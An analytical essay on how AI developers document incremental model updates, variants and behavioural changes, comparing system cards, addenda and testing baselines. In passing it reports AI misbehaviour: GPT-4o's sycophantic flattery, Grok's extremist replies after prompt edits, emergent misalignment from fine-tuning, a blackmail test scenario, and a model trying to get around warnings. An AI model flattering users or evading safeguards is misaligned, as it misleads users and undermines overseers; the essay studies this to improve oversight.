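Google DeepMind published a new card for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, but much of it refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, the model that 3.1 Pro is based on. Ten fields in the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) do this, including training data, known limitations, safety policies, and risks and mitigations. Some text also seems to be left over from other cards. For example, a footnote describes the tone scores as comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the table compares the model with Gemini 3 Pro.

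Google ran a new, full set of dangerous-capability tests under its framework, mostly using Deep Think, a mode in which the model spends more computation on a problem. On a set of AI research tasks, the average score rose from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro to 1.27, where 1 is the human baseline. The model also solved three tests of awareness of its own situation almost every time, which no earlier model had done consistently. It remained below Google's alert thresholds in every field except cybersecurity, where Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the threshold. After extra cybersecurity tests, Google concluded that the new model was better at hacking but still below the critical level.

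Google did not state how much better. For details, it refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* from November 2025, three months before Gemini 3.1 Pro came out. That report can explain the methods but presumably not the new model's results. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary on the release, calls the card "thin", which is a fair description of the document but not of the testing.

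Google's nine-page "new card" covers a fuller evaluation of dangerous capabilities than Anthropic's 22-page "addendum", but the addendum has many more figures. Requiring a new card for every update would not by itself have improved either document.

### Results for a version nobody can use

Even a full card can describe an earlier version of a model than the one released, because testing takes weeks and developers often continue training in the meantime. If that extra training makes the model more capable or less cautious, the published results will understate its risks.

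OpenAI faced this criticism when its December 2024 safety report for o1 contained results for a different version from the one it deployed, as TechCrunch noted in its article on GPT-4.1. The objection applies even if the deployed version is no more dangerous. Customers who read that a model refused a certain share of harmful requests will assume the figure applies to the model on sale, and nobody can tell how far off it is without testing that model.

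Developers have since become more explicit about testing snapshots other than the released model, but they still do it. OpenAI based its conclusions about GPT-5.1's hacking and AI research skills on "near-final checkpoints", meaning snapshots from shortly before the end of training. It used final checkpoints for GPT-5.2 a month later. Irregular and Apollo Research both received near-final versions of GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI described as representative. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.1 would resort to blackmail in a simulated scenario and disclosed that it had used models "extremely similar, but not identical" to the released one.

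Having outside testers work on a near-final version is a sensible compromise, since they would otherwise have to start after launch or delay it. The developer can reduce uncertainty about whether the results apply to the final version by repeating a few of the cheaper tests on it and publishing both sets of results. If the scores match, the results of the expensive tests probably still apply.

Addenda can widen the mismatch between the model tested and the model in use. Suppose a developer tests a near-final version of K, releases the final one, and then issues K 1.1 with an addendum that relies on the original biology results. Those results come from a model two versions earlier than the one in use, even if each change was small.

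### How small steps add up

Epoch AI's capabilities index gives a rough measure of how far the GPT-5 series moved in this way. In the 2026 edition, the scores are:

| Model | Index score | Gain over the model above | Total gain since GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.2 | 2.4 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.6 | 2.4 | 8.6 |

No step is larger than 3.8 points, but the total from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 is 8.6, more than the 7.3 points between o1 (142.7) and GPT-5. Almost everyone regarded GPT-5 as a new model that needed a new card, while GPT-5.5's name suggests an update.

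OpenAI published full results along the way in the GPT-5 series, so it was not avoiding tests. But if it had treated every version like GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 would have depended on detailed dangerous-capability results from a model 8.6 points weaker.

General scores can also miss a change in one dangerous skill. In December 2025, OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 had no plausible chance of reaching the High threshold for cybersecurity. Twelve weeks later, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored only 2.4 index points higher, but OpenAI treated it as High because it could no longer rule out that the model reached the threshold. In Irregular's tests of long, multi-stage attacks, GPT-5.4 Thinking solved 5 of 11 challenges, while GPT-5.2 solved one. A developer that looked only at the general gain would have had little reason to test hacking again.

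### Why the baseline matters

Whether a rule ever calls for a full evaluation depends on the baseline model, the earlier model with which the developer compares the new one. Suppose a developer must run a full evaluation whenever a model gains at least T points. Let s₀ be the score of the last fully evaluated model and sₙ the score of the nth update after it. The developer could apply either of two rules:

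- compare with the previous version: sₙ − sₙ₋₁ ≥ T
- compare with the last fully evaluated model: sₙ − s₀ ≥ T

The total gain is the sum of the steps:

sₙ − s₀ = (s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + … + (sₙ − sₙ₋₁)

If a developer compares each update with the previous version, and every update gains less than T points, it never has to run a full evaluation, even though the total gain can grow without limit. If it instead compares each update with the last fully evaluated model, and each update gains at least d points, it will have to run a full evaluation after at most T ÷ d updates, rounded up.

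Here is what the two rules would have required for the GPT-5 series, starting from a full evaluation of GPT-5. Under the second rule, each new full evaluation becomes the new baseline.

| Gain that requires a full evaluation | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the last fully evaluated model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 |
| 3 points | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 |
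| 5 points | None | GPT-5.4 |
| 7.3 points (the gain from o1 to GPT-5) | None | GPT-5.5 |

The baseline affects the result only when the threshold is high. A company can then also influence the result through its release schedule. If OpenAI had skipped GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and released GPT-5.5 directly, the same 8.6 points would have met every threshold in the table under both rules.

The second rule works only if a partial assessment does not reset the baseline. Anthropic's fourfold rule worked this way, so after the abridged tests of Opus 4.1 the company would still have had to compare its next model with Opus 4.

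A developer can also compare an update with its best model. Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. This comparison makes sense if the company has thoroughly tested the stronger model. But if only selected partners can use the stronger model, the public version could improve a lot without exceeding it. The stronger model's safeguards and limited access would not protect anyone from the public version.

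Comparisons in the GPT-5 series show how the choice of baseline affects what readers conclude. GPT-5.1 Instant did better than the August snapshot of GPT-5 Instant on every test of forbidden content, but slightly worse than the October snapshot on sexual content, violence, mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI reported both comparisons. If it had reported only the first, readers would not have seen the declines.

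The choice of baseline was less obvious for GPT-5.4 Thinking because there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking. OpenAI used GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main baseline, but for hacking it also compared the new model with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. In the 11 simulated network attacks with results for both Thinking models, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 7 and GPT-5.4 in 10. In the full set of 15, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 11 and GPT-5.3-Codex in 12. Whether GPT-5.4 was clearly better at hacking or slightly worse therefore depends on the baseline. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) similarly uses GPT-5.3 Instant as its main baseline because there was no GPT-5.4 Instant.

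Whether a model reaches a fixed danger level doesn't depend on earlier models. Google's alert thresholds and OpenAI's High threshold both work this way. But the developer still has to test often enough to notice when a model reaches that level, and a rule for when to test usually needs a baseline for comparison.

### The case for addenda

Addenda are quicker to write than full cards, and companies now release models weeks apart. If every small update needed a complete study, a developer might delay useful fixes or save up improvements for one large release, which would be harder to test. The October 2025 changes to how GPT-5 Instant responds to people in distress are an example of a useful fix that might have been delayed.

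A fast release schedule only partly justifies shorter documentation. OpenAI published its detailed document on GPT-5.2 less than a month after the short addendum on GPT-5.1. A company with automated tests already in place can evidently rerun most of them on a tight schedule. Expert studies and outside testing take longer, so relying on an earlier model's results is easiest to justify there.

Less repetition is a more convincing benefit. The cards for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking contain near-identical passages on how 19 PhD scientists set the baseline for a biology test and why each hacking test is limited. A reader of one card has to search the next for the new results. Anthropic's Opus 4.1 addendum refers to the earlier card for methods and puts the two models' scores side by side, so a customer deciding whether to upgrade can find the differences in a few minutes.

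### Scattered evidence and inherited claims

The drawback is that a reader may need several documents to understand one model. For GPT-5.3 Instant's safeguards, OpenAI refers readers to the GPT-5.2 document, which refers them to the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Corrections can be scattered too. According to the changelog in the Claude Opus 4 card, Anthropic published the correct cheating figures for that model in the Opus 4.1 addendum and only later fixed the original card. Until then, anyone who read only the original card had the wrong figures.

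Readers also cannot safely compare scores from different documents. GPT-5.1 Thinking scores 0.930 on requests involving violence in the GPT-5.2 document, but 0.800 in the category of the same name in the GPT-5.5 card. OpenAI warns that values for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may vary "slightly", but this difference is larger than most differences between successive models. Either the test or the model had changed. OpenAI also updated HealthBench, a test of health advice, between the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 cards. GPT-5.4 scored 62.6 in its own card but 55.7 on the new version, on which GPT-5.5 had an unadjusted score of 58.4. Comparing the scores from each model's own card would therefore wrongly suggest a decline.

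The best remedy is to rerun the older models, as OpenAI did for its GPT-5.5 card. The card compares four generations of models on forbidden content, so readers can see the total change as well as the latest step. Edited cards need a changelog for the same reason. OpenAI marked one section of the GPT-5.4 Thinking card as updated on 24 April 2026 without listing what it had changed, whereas Anthropic recorded the exact wording change when it corrected the Opus 4.8 card.

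Inherited claims are the more serious problem, because a developer may repeat a conclusion long after anyone last tested it. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI ran new tests of biological knowledge but referred to the GPT-5 card for the safeguards against misuse of that knowledge, and published no new tests of those safeguards. Some safeguards, such as filters outside the model, may work equally well with any version, but others depend on the model's own refusals, which had changed. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored lower than earlier models on one biology test because it refused more often, so the change was probably an improvement in that case.

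A comparison with the previous model is also only as reliable as the tests behind it. If a test doesn't measure what matters, "similar to the previous model" may mean only that both models passed the same weak test. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that several of Anthropic's reassuring conclusions rest on comparisons or evaluations that the card's own findings put in doubt. It argues that the reassurance sometimes goes further than the evidence, but does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

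## Changes to a model's personality and behaviour

Most updates in the GPT-5 series came with a new version number or clearly higher test scores, which gave outsiders a reason to ask what else had changed. But an update can change how a model treats people while leaving its name and abilities almost the same. In April 2025, an OpenAI update of this kind made GPT-4o sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them even when this was bad for them. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

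### How GPT-4o became sycophantic

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* came out within days and blamed too much emphasis on short-term user feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, is much more detailed and discloses that some of OpenAI's testers had doubts, which the first account left out.

OpenAI made the update through post-training. In one stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI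 believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the total rewards are:

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

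flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The honest answer scores higher than the flattering one as long as the weight w is below one third. When w is 0.2, the honest answer scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. When w is 0.4, the scores are 0.68 and 0.72, so training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights, and the company called its explanation an early assessment.

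### The tests the update passed

Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare their reactions with other users'. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while.

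The A/B tests were a poor check on this update because they partly measured what the training had rewarded. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in both, so a model trained to win approval would also do well in the tests.

Expert testers came closest to noticing the problem. They talk to each new model before launch, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some thought the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and its good test results, and it launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, thought the biggest mistake of the episode was trusting the automated and A/B tests over the testers. This is easier to see in hindsight, and a company that stopped every launch because a model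 felt slightly off would release very little. But OpenAI could have asked its testers to check for sycophancy, a risk it already knew about.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt (also called the system message). On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

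### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. On 25 April its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company had improved GPT-4o's "intelligence and personality". The entry for that day in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions better timing in saving memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and subtle changes that made the model more proactive, but not the new reward signal. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that OpenAI gave no new benchmark scores because the improvements were hard to quantify. According to The Decoder, Altman admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery, and promised a fix.

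Such brief notices were normal for GPT-4o. In August 2024, OpenAI described an update as "bug fixes and performance improvements" and said it was not a new frontier-class model. The company wrote that it would have liked to explain exactly how the answers differed, but that measuring and describing such changes was still a research problem. Willison (2025) was frustrated that OpenAI announced the March 2025 update in a single tweet, since the new version went straight to second place on LM Arena, a popular leaderboard.

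The release notes list six updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT from August 2024 to April 2025 and don't mention a safety report for any of them. OpenAI published an addendum when it added image generation to GPT-4o, but that was a new type of output. In its May account, OpenAI wrote that it describes its safety testing in system cards "for big new launches", and it evidently did not count these updates among them.

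### Why the usual triggers missed it

GPT-4o kept its name, so a rule about new models might not have applied. Its abilities had not changed much either. OpenAI checked for dangerous capabilities only in "potentially frontier models", and its Preparedness Framework covers incremental updates with unexpectedly significant gains in capability. A tendency to flatter people is not a capability in this sense. Anthropic's fourfold rule would not have covered the change for the same reason. California's phrase "substantially modified" might have covered it had the law been in force, but the risk summaries the law requires are about catastrophes, which do not include a chatbot encouraging someone's bad decision.

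Requiring OpenAI to publish a report would not necessarily have helped. OpenAI had no sycophancy results to publish, so even an honest report on 25 April would have contained mostly good scores. It would have warned readers only if OpenAI had also disclosed the testers' doubts or listed the harms it had not tested for.

### What OpenAI promised and what it has done

In May 2025 OpenAI made several promises about later updates:

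- to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- to add sycophancy tests to its release process
- to give more weight to expert testers
- in some cases, to let volunteers try a model first in an "alpha" phase
- to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT, and to explain the known limitations of incremental ones

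It did not promise a system card or an addendum for updates of this kind.

Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported sycophancy results. On an offline test where lower scores are better, the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69 percent less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75 percent less common among paying users. The card gives no score for the withdrawn April version, so readers cannot tell how much more sycophantic it was than its replacement.

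OpenAI achieved this partly by scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward in training. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the improvement but warns that such training may eventually teach models to use flattery that people don't notice. This is a reasonable concern if OpenAI tests models with the same kind of score it trains them on. The A/B figures are somewhat more reassuring because they come from real conversations, although an automatic grader could miss subtle flattery there too.

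Later documents focus on related harms. The GPT-5.1 addendum has no sycophancy score, and the contents list of OpenAI's August system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for it internally, but customers cannot use these two documents to track how it changes between models.

OpenAI's record on announcing updates is mixed. Its release notes now cover quite small changes, such as a March 2026 update that made GPT-5.3 Instant use fewer teasing phrases like "You'll never believe". But neither that entry nor those for the February and May 2026 updates to the Instant models mention known limitations. OpenAI has also disclosed some changes late. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of o4-mini because its monitoring had detected more flagged content. It had deployed that version less than a week earlier to adjust the length of answers. The release notes have an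 entry for the withdrawal but none for the original change.

### The addendum on sensitive conversations

The October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant is the clearest case of OpenAI documenting a change in behaviour. OpenAI wanted the model to respond better to people in distress, so it wrote two new tests, one for whether the model encourages unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and one for how it responds to signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI ran both on the old and new versions and repeated its usual tests. The table shows some of the results, where higher is better and the maximum is 1.

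| Test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Sexual content, exploitative | 0.785 | 0.910 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |
| Accuracy on short factual questions | 0.46 | 0.44 |

On the mental health test, the August version broke OpenAI's rules in nearly three quarters of cases. OpenAI had built the test from situations that its models handled badly, so the figure doesn't mean that the model failed most distressed users. GPT-5's original system card contained no such result because the tests did not exist when the August version launched. OpenAI published the addendum on 27 October, 24 days after the update, when the August version was no longer the default.

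OpenAI then added both subjects to its standard safety tests, as it announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. It launched GPT-5.1 Instant even though the model did slightly worse on both, and promised to investigate further. By May 2026 it was also simulating long conversations in which an artificial user reacts to the model's answers. These simulations can reveal problems that build up over many turns.

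The August 2026 card also includes scores for two updates that OpenAI had made to GPT-5.5 Instant without changing its name. The release note for the May update promised answers that were easier to read, more natural and better paced. Some of its safety scores changed considerably:

| Test | Original GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 |
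| Sexual content involving minors | 0.829 | 0.991 | 0.939 |
| Gore | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.967 |

Some of the change in the gore score may be noise, since the original model scored 0.703 on that test in its own card. The two scores for sexual content differ by at most 0.03 between the cards, so those improvements are probably real. Nobody could have guessed them from a note about readability, and the same would be true if the scores had declined.

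The release described in the same card tested OpenAI's promise to block launches even when A/B tests look good. The new version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 in the simulated conversations about self-harm, a statistically significant drop from 0.967. OpenAI released it because undesirable answers had not become more common in online experiments. This is a better reason than OpenAI had in April 2025, because the experiments counted undesirable answers and not just approval, and the new score was still higher than that of the original GPT-5.5 Instant.

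Small experiments can miss rare harms. Suppose an update causes a serious failure for one user in 100,000 each week. Among 500 million users, there would be 5,000 cases a week. A one-week test on 50,000 people would produce half a case on average, with about a 61 percent chance (e^(−0.5)) of seeing none. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-5.1 addendum that its A/B results on sensitive subjects had wide error bars for this reason.

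### When only the system prompt changes

A company can change a model's behaviour without retraining it by editing the system prompt. OpenAI did this as an emergency measure during the April incident, and again in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. The weights stay the same, so a rule triggered by retraining would not cover these edits. In its GPT-5 card, OpenAI describes system prompts as easy to modify but more limited in their effect than post-training.

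Their effect can still be severe, as three incidents involving xAI's chatbot Grok showed in 2025. In February, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change without approval. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the prompt that had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks on changes and monitor the bot around the clock.

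The worst incident came in July, when Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In an apology on X, xAI said the cause was an update to the code that supplied the bot's instructions, not the underlying language model. The update had been active for 16 hours. By removing instructions one at a time, the company had identified several that contributed to the behaviour. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way like a human. As a result, Grok copied the extremist views of some users it was replying to.

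Outsiders have only xAI's statement as evidence that the model itself did not cause the problem. If the explanation is right, a new system card for the model would have been almost useless, because the same weights behaved acceptably with other instructions. Publishing the prompt takes less work than writing a system card, and it shows outsiders exactly what changed, which they cannot see from a change to billions of weights. But the instruction to reply like a human looks harmless, so a company would still need to test the new prompt with hostile posts to find out what it does.

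### Small training changes with wide effects

Several experiments show that a small change in training can also affect behaviour it was not meant to change, so a developer cannot safely test only the behaviour it meant to change. In the original study of emergent misalignment, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on only 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model became hostile and gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was lower on a broader set of questions.

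Training on data other than code can also produce the effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained open models on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40 percent of the time, and more than 99 percent of the answers were coherent. Even a model with half a billion parameters showed the effect. In replications from 2026, the effect also appeared in other models, including GPT-4.1, but its strength varied.

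A different experiment is closer to the GPT-4o case because it changed models' personalities. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) describes training five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates on factual and medical questions were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and they more often confirmed users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. Versions trained to sound colder did not become less accurate in this way, so fine-tuning in general was probably not the cause.

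These results show that such changes can happen, but not how often they happen in commercial updates. The misalignment experiments used deliberately bad data, whereas a developer would normally mix many kinds of data and test the result. Researchers at OpenAI also found that training a misaligned model on just a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its behaviour. Still, the warmth experiment used the kind of training that a company might use to make a chatbot friendlier, and benchmarks of general ability did not reveal the harm.

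### A full report or a short notice

These side effects are the main argument for full reports. A developer that tests only the changes it intended can miss accidental ones, which then reach a very large number of people at once. Outsiders also have few other sources of information. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, notes that little is known about how chatbots behave across hundreds of millions of users, apart from a few reports by OpenAI and Anthropic. It also mentions legal filings that cite OpenAI's GPT-5 card as evidence of inadequate testing. The claim of inadequate testing is an allegation, but the card gave critics something specific to challenge.

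The main objection is that such updates are too frequent. From 22 January to 6 August 2026, OpenAI changed or replaced ChatGPT's Instant model eight times, about once every four weeks. At least three of these changes came with a system card. Much of a full card covers biological weapons, hacking and AI research, which a friendlier tone is unlikely to affect. A duty to publish a full report first would also have stopped OpenAI from editing GPT-4o's system prompt on the Sunday night it recognised the problem.

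A short notice with test results seems the better choice for most behavioural updates, but the tests need to cover more than the intended change. For the April 2025 update, a notice with tests of only the intended changes would have covered memory and science problems and missed the flattery. The developer would need to run the same broad set of behavioural tests every time, including long conversations and cases where the user is wrong, and publish the results at launch. The October addendum had roughly the right length and content, but it came more than three weeks late and did not include a sycophancy test.

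This would add little work for a company that already runs the tests. OpenAI includes mental health and emotional reliance in its review before each release, so it probably had some scores for the May 2026 update when it wrote the note about readability. It also has a place to publish them. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a dated change log, which OpenAI used within four weeks of launch to record corrected health scores and new appendices on later products.

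## Smaller, cheaper, distilled and higher-effort variants

Some variants, such as OpenAI's mini and nano models, Google's Flash and Flash-Lite, and Anthropic's Haiku, can come with much less safety documentation than the flagship. The usual argument is that the variant is less capable than a larger model the developer has already tested, so that model's results set an upper limit on the variant's risk.

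That limit is useful only if the sibling stayed below the danger level. Let b be the big model's score on a hacking test, v the variant's score, and T the score at which the developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards. If the variant is weaker, then v ≤ b, and there are two possibilities:

- If b < T, then v < T, so the variant doesn't need the stronger safeguards.
- If b ≥ T, then v could be above or below T.

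OpenAI could rely on the argument while its flagships stayed below its High threshold. It could no longer do so for biology and chemistry with GPT-5, which it treated as High in those areas. When a flagship is above the threshold, the developer has to test the variant or assume it is as dangerous as the flagship.

### Capability, safeguards and price

The argument assumes that the variant is weaker in every dangerous field, but a lower overall score doesn't guarantee that. A small model trained mainly on computer code, for example, could be better at hacking than the larger model while knowing much less about biology. A smaller model can even score higher overall, as o1-mini did when it slightly outscored o1-preview on Epoch AI's index.

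Safeguards such as external filters may carry over to a smaller model, but the developer still has to train that model to refuse harmful requests and check that the training worked.

The argument also ignores price. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose an attacker can afford ten attempts with a flagship model that succeeds 10 percent of the time. The chance of at least one success is about 65 percent. A variant at a fifth of the price allows 50 attempts for the same money, so if it succeeds 8 percent of the time, the chance rises to about 98 percent. The variant would match the flagship's 65 percent even if only about 2 percent of its attempts succeeded.

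This calculation exaggerates the danger in some fields. A model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time, however cheap it is. The attacker must also be able to recognise a success, which is often easy in hacking, where they either get into a system or don't, but much harder in biology, where checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory.

The EU's exception for "similarly safe or safer" models requires a developer to check capability and safeguards before relying on a related model's results. A developer that informally argues its model is similarly safe may skip both checks.

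### Mini, Flash and Haiku

OpenAI has published system cards for some of its small models but not others. It published none for GPT-4.1 mini or nano, for the same reason it gave for GPT-4.1. Two days after releasing those models, it released o4-mini with a system card shared with the larger o3, and reported that neither reached its High threshold in any field.

By July 2026 OpenAI was documenting small models together with the flagship. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI treated all three as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but none as High in AI self-improvement. It adapted the safeguards to each model's capabilities.

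The ratings show why a cheap model needs its own assessment. A customer who knew only that Luna was weaker than Sol could easily have assumed that it was below the High threshold. Similarly, OpenAI described the performance of Terra, July's middle model, as competitive with that of GPT-5.5, its April flagship, at half the cost.

OpenAI has since used several formats for the smaller GPT-6 models. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (7 October 2026) documents an update to those two models, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (26 October 2026) introduces GPT-6.1 Terra. Both have sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection, mental health and deception, so OpenAI did not simply infer the smaller models' behaviour from Astra's. Assessing behaviour separately makes sense even if the developer infers dangerous capabilities from a larger model in the same family, because there is no reason to expect a weaker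 model to refuse more reliably.

Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5 directly and used the results to justify lighter safeguards. In its October 2025 launch announcement, the company wrote that the model posed only limited risks of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It therefore released Haiku 4.5 under its ASL-2 standard, which is less restrictive than the ASL-3 standard it applied to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Results from those larger models could not have supported that decision. In Anthropic's automated alignment tests, Haiku 4.5 also misbehaved less often than either of them.

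Google's Flash models are harder to assess. In July 2026 Google faced a complaint that Gemini 3.5 had no safety report comparable to those of its rivals. Google DeepMind's public list gives 19 May as the latest date for the Gemini 3.5 Flash model card, so the card existed about two months before the complaint. The Flash-Lite card is dated 21 July. The complaint is wrong if it means that Google published nothing.

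It may still be right about the depth of the documentation, since Google reserves its full safety reports for its most powerful models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, by contrast, rates each of three models in three fields of dangerous capability. The dates of Google's cards don't show whether Google ran equally thorough tests on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

A bigger problem with relying on a larger sibling is that some Flash models have no documented Pro model with the same version number. By early September, the same list had cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, but its newest Pro model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026. A later Flash model might well be more capable than an older Pro, so the name "Flash" indicates speed and price but doesn't identify a stronger model whose results could set a limit.

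### GPT-6.1 Sol

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol is a difficult case for the usual argument because OpenAI advertised it as almost as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026 as its first model rated Critical, its highest danger level, for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the rating means Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

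OpenAI isolated Astra more strictly inside the company, encrypted saved copies of it, and required an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. For customers, it added automatic monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring had a "significant compute cost", which makes it harder to offer on a cheap model.

GPT-6.1 Sol followed on 29 September. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* claims that the model nearly matches Astra at coding, computer use and professional work at a fifth of Astra's standard token prices. The name gives little idea of the model's rank, since Sol was the most powerful version of GPT-5.6 but a middle-tier model in the GPT-6 series (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*).

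Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports some of OpenAI's results. Higher scores are better in the first two rows of the table, and lower rates are better in the last two.

| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 6.4 points below GPT-6.1 Sol | – | Equal to GPT-6.1 Sol |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline set (computer use) | 7 points below GPT-6.1 Sol | – | 2.1 points above GPT-6.1 Sol |
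| Failures in a computer-use safety stress test | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Attempts to get around warnings | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-6.1 Sol was much safer than the previous Sol on both safety tests, but it failed the stress test about 1.8 times as often as Astra and tried to get around warnings about a third more often. A customer who relied on Astra's results would have underestimated how often Sol misbehaves.

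Sol's lower price could widen the difference. If a business spent the same amount on Sol as on Astra and ran five times as many tasks, it would see about nine times as many failures at the stress-test rates. The tests use deliberately difficult situations, so real failure rates should be much lower for both models, and their ratio may differ.

OpenAI did test GPT-6.1 Sol's behaviour. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance* quotes the company as reporting that the model failed less often than GPT-6 Sol in tests of whether it admits that a search tool is broken, respects explicit restrictions and avoids unauthorised outcomes. OpenAI also saw no attempts to bypass an automated safety reviewer. These tests closely match section headings in Astra's system card, so at least part of Astra's alignment testing seems to have become standard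 for cheaper models.

However, these results don't show whether GPT-6.1 Sol reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Software engineering skill is relevant, but the threshold concerns finding and exploiting flaws independently. Digital Trends gives no cybersecurity rating for Sol. Astra's Critical rating doesn't show whether Sol reached the threshold either, because a slightly weaker model could fall on either side of it. If Sol did reach it, customers would want to know whether its safeguards were as strong as Astra's.

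There is also some doubt about which sibling to use for comparison. The day before the launch, OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which shares Sol's version number. Internal tests had found that model more capable than GPT-6 Astra but worse at staying within limits set by users, while GPT-6.1 Sol had improved on its own predecessor in this respect. A developer therefore couldn't have predicted one model's behaviour from the other's.

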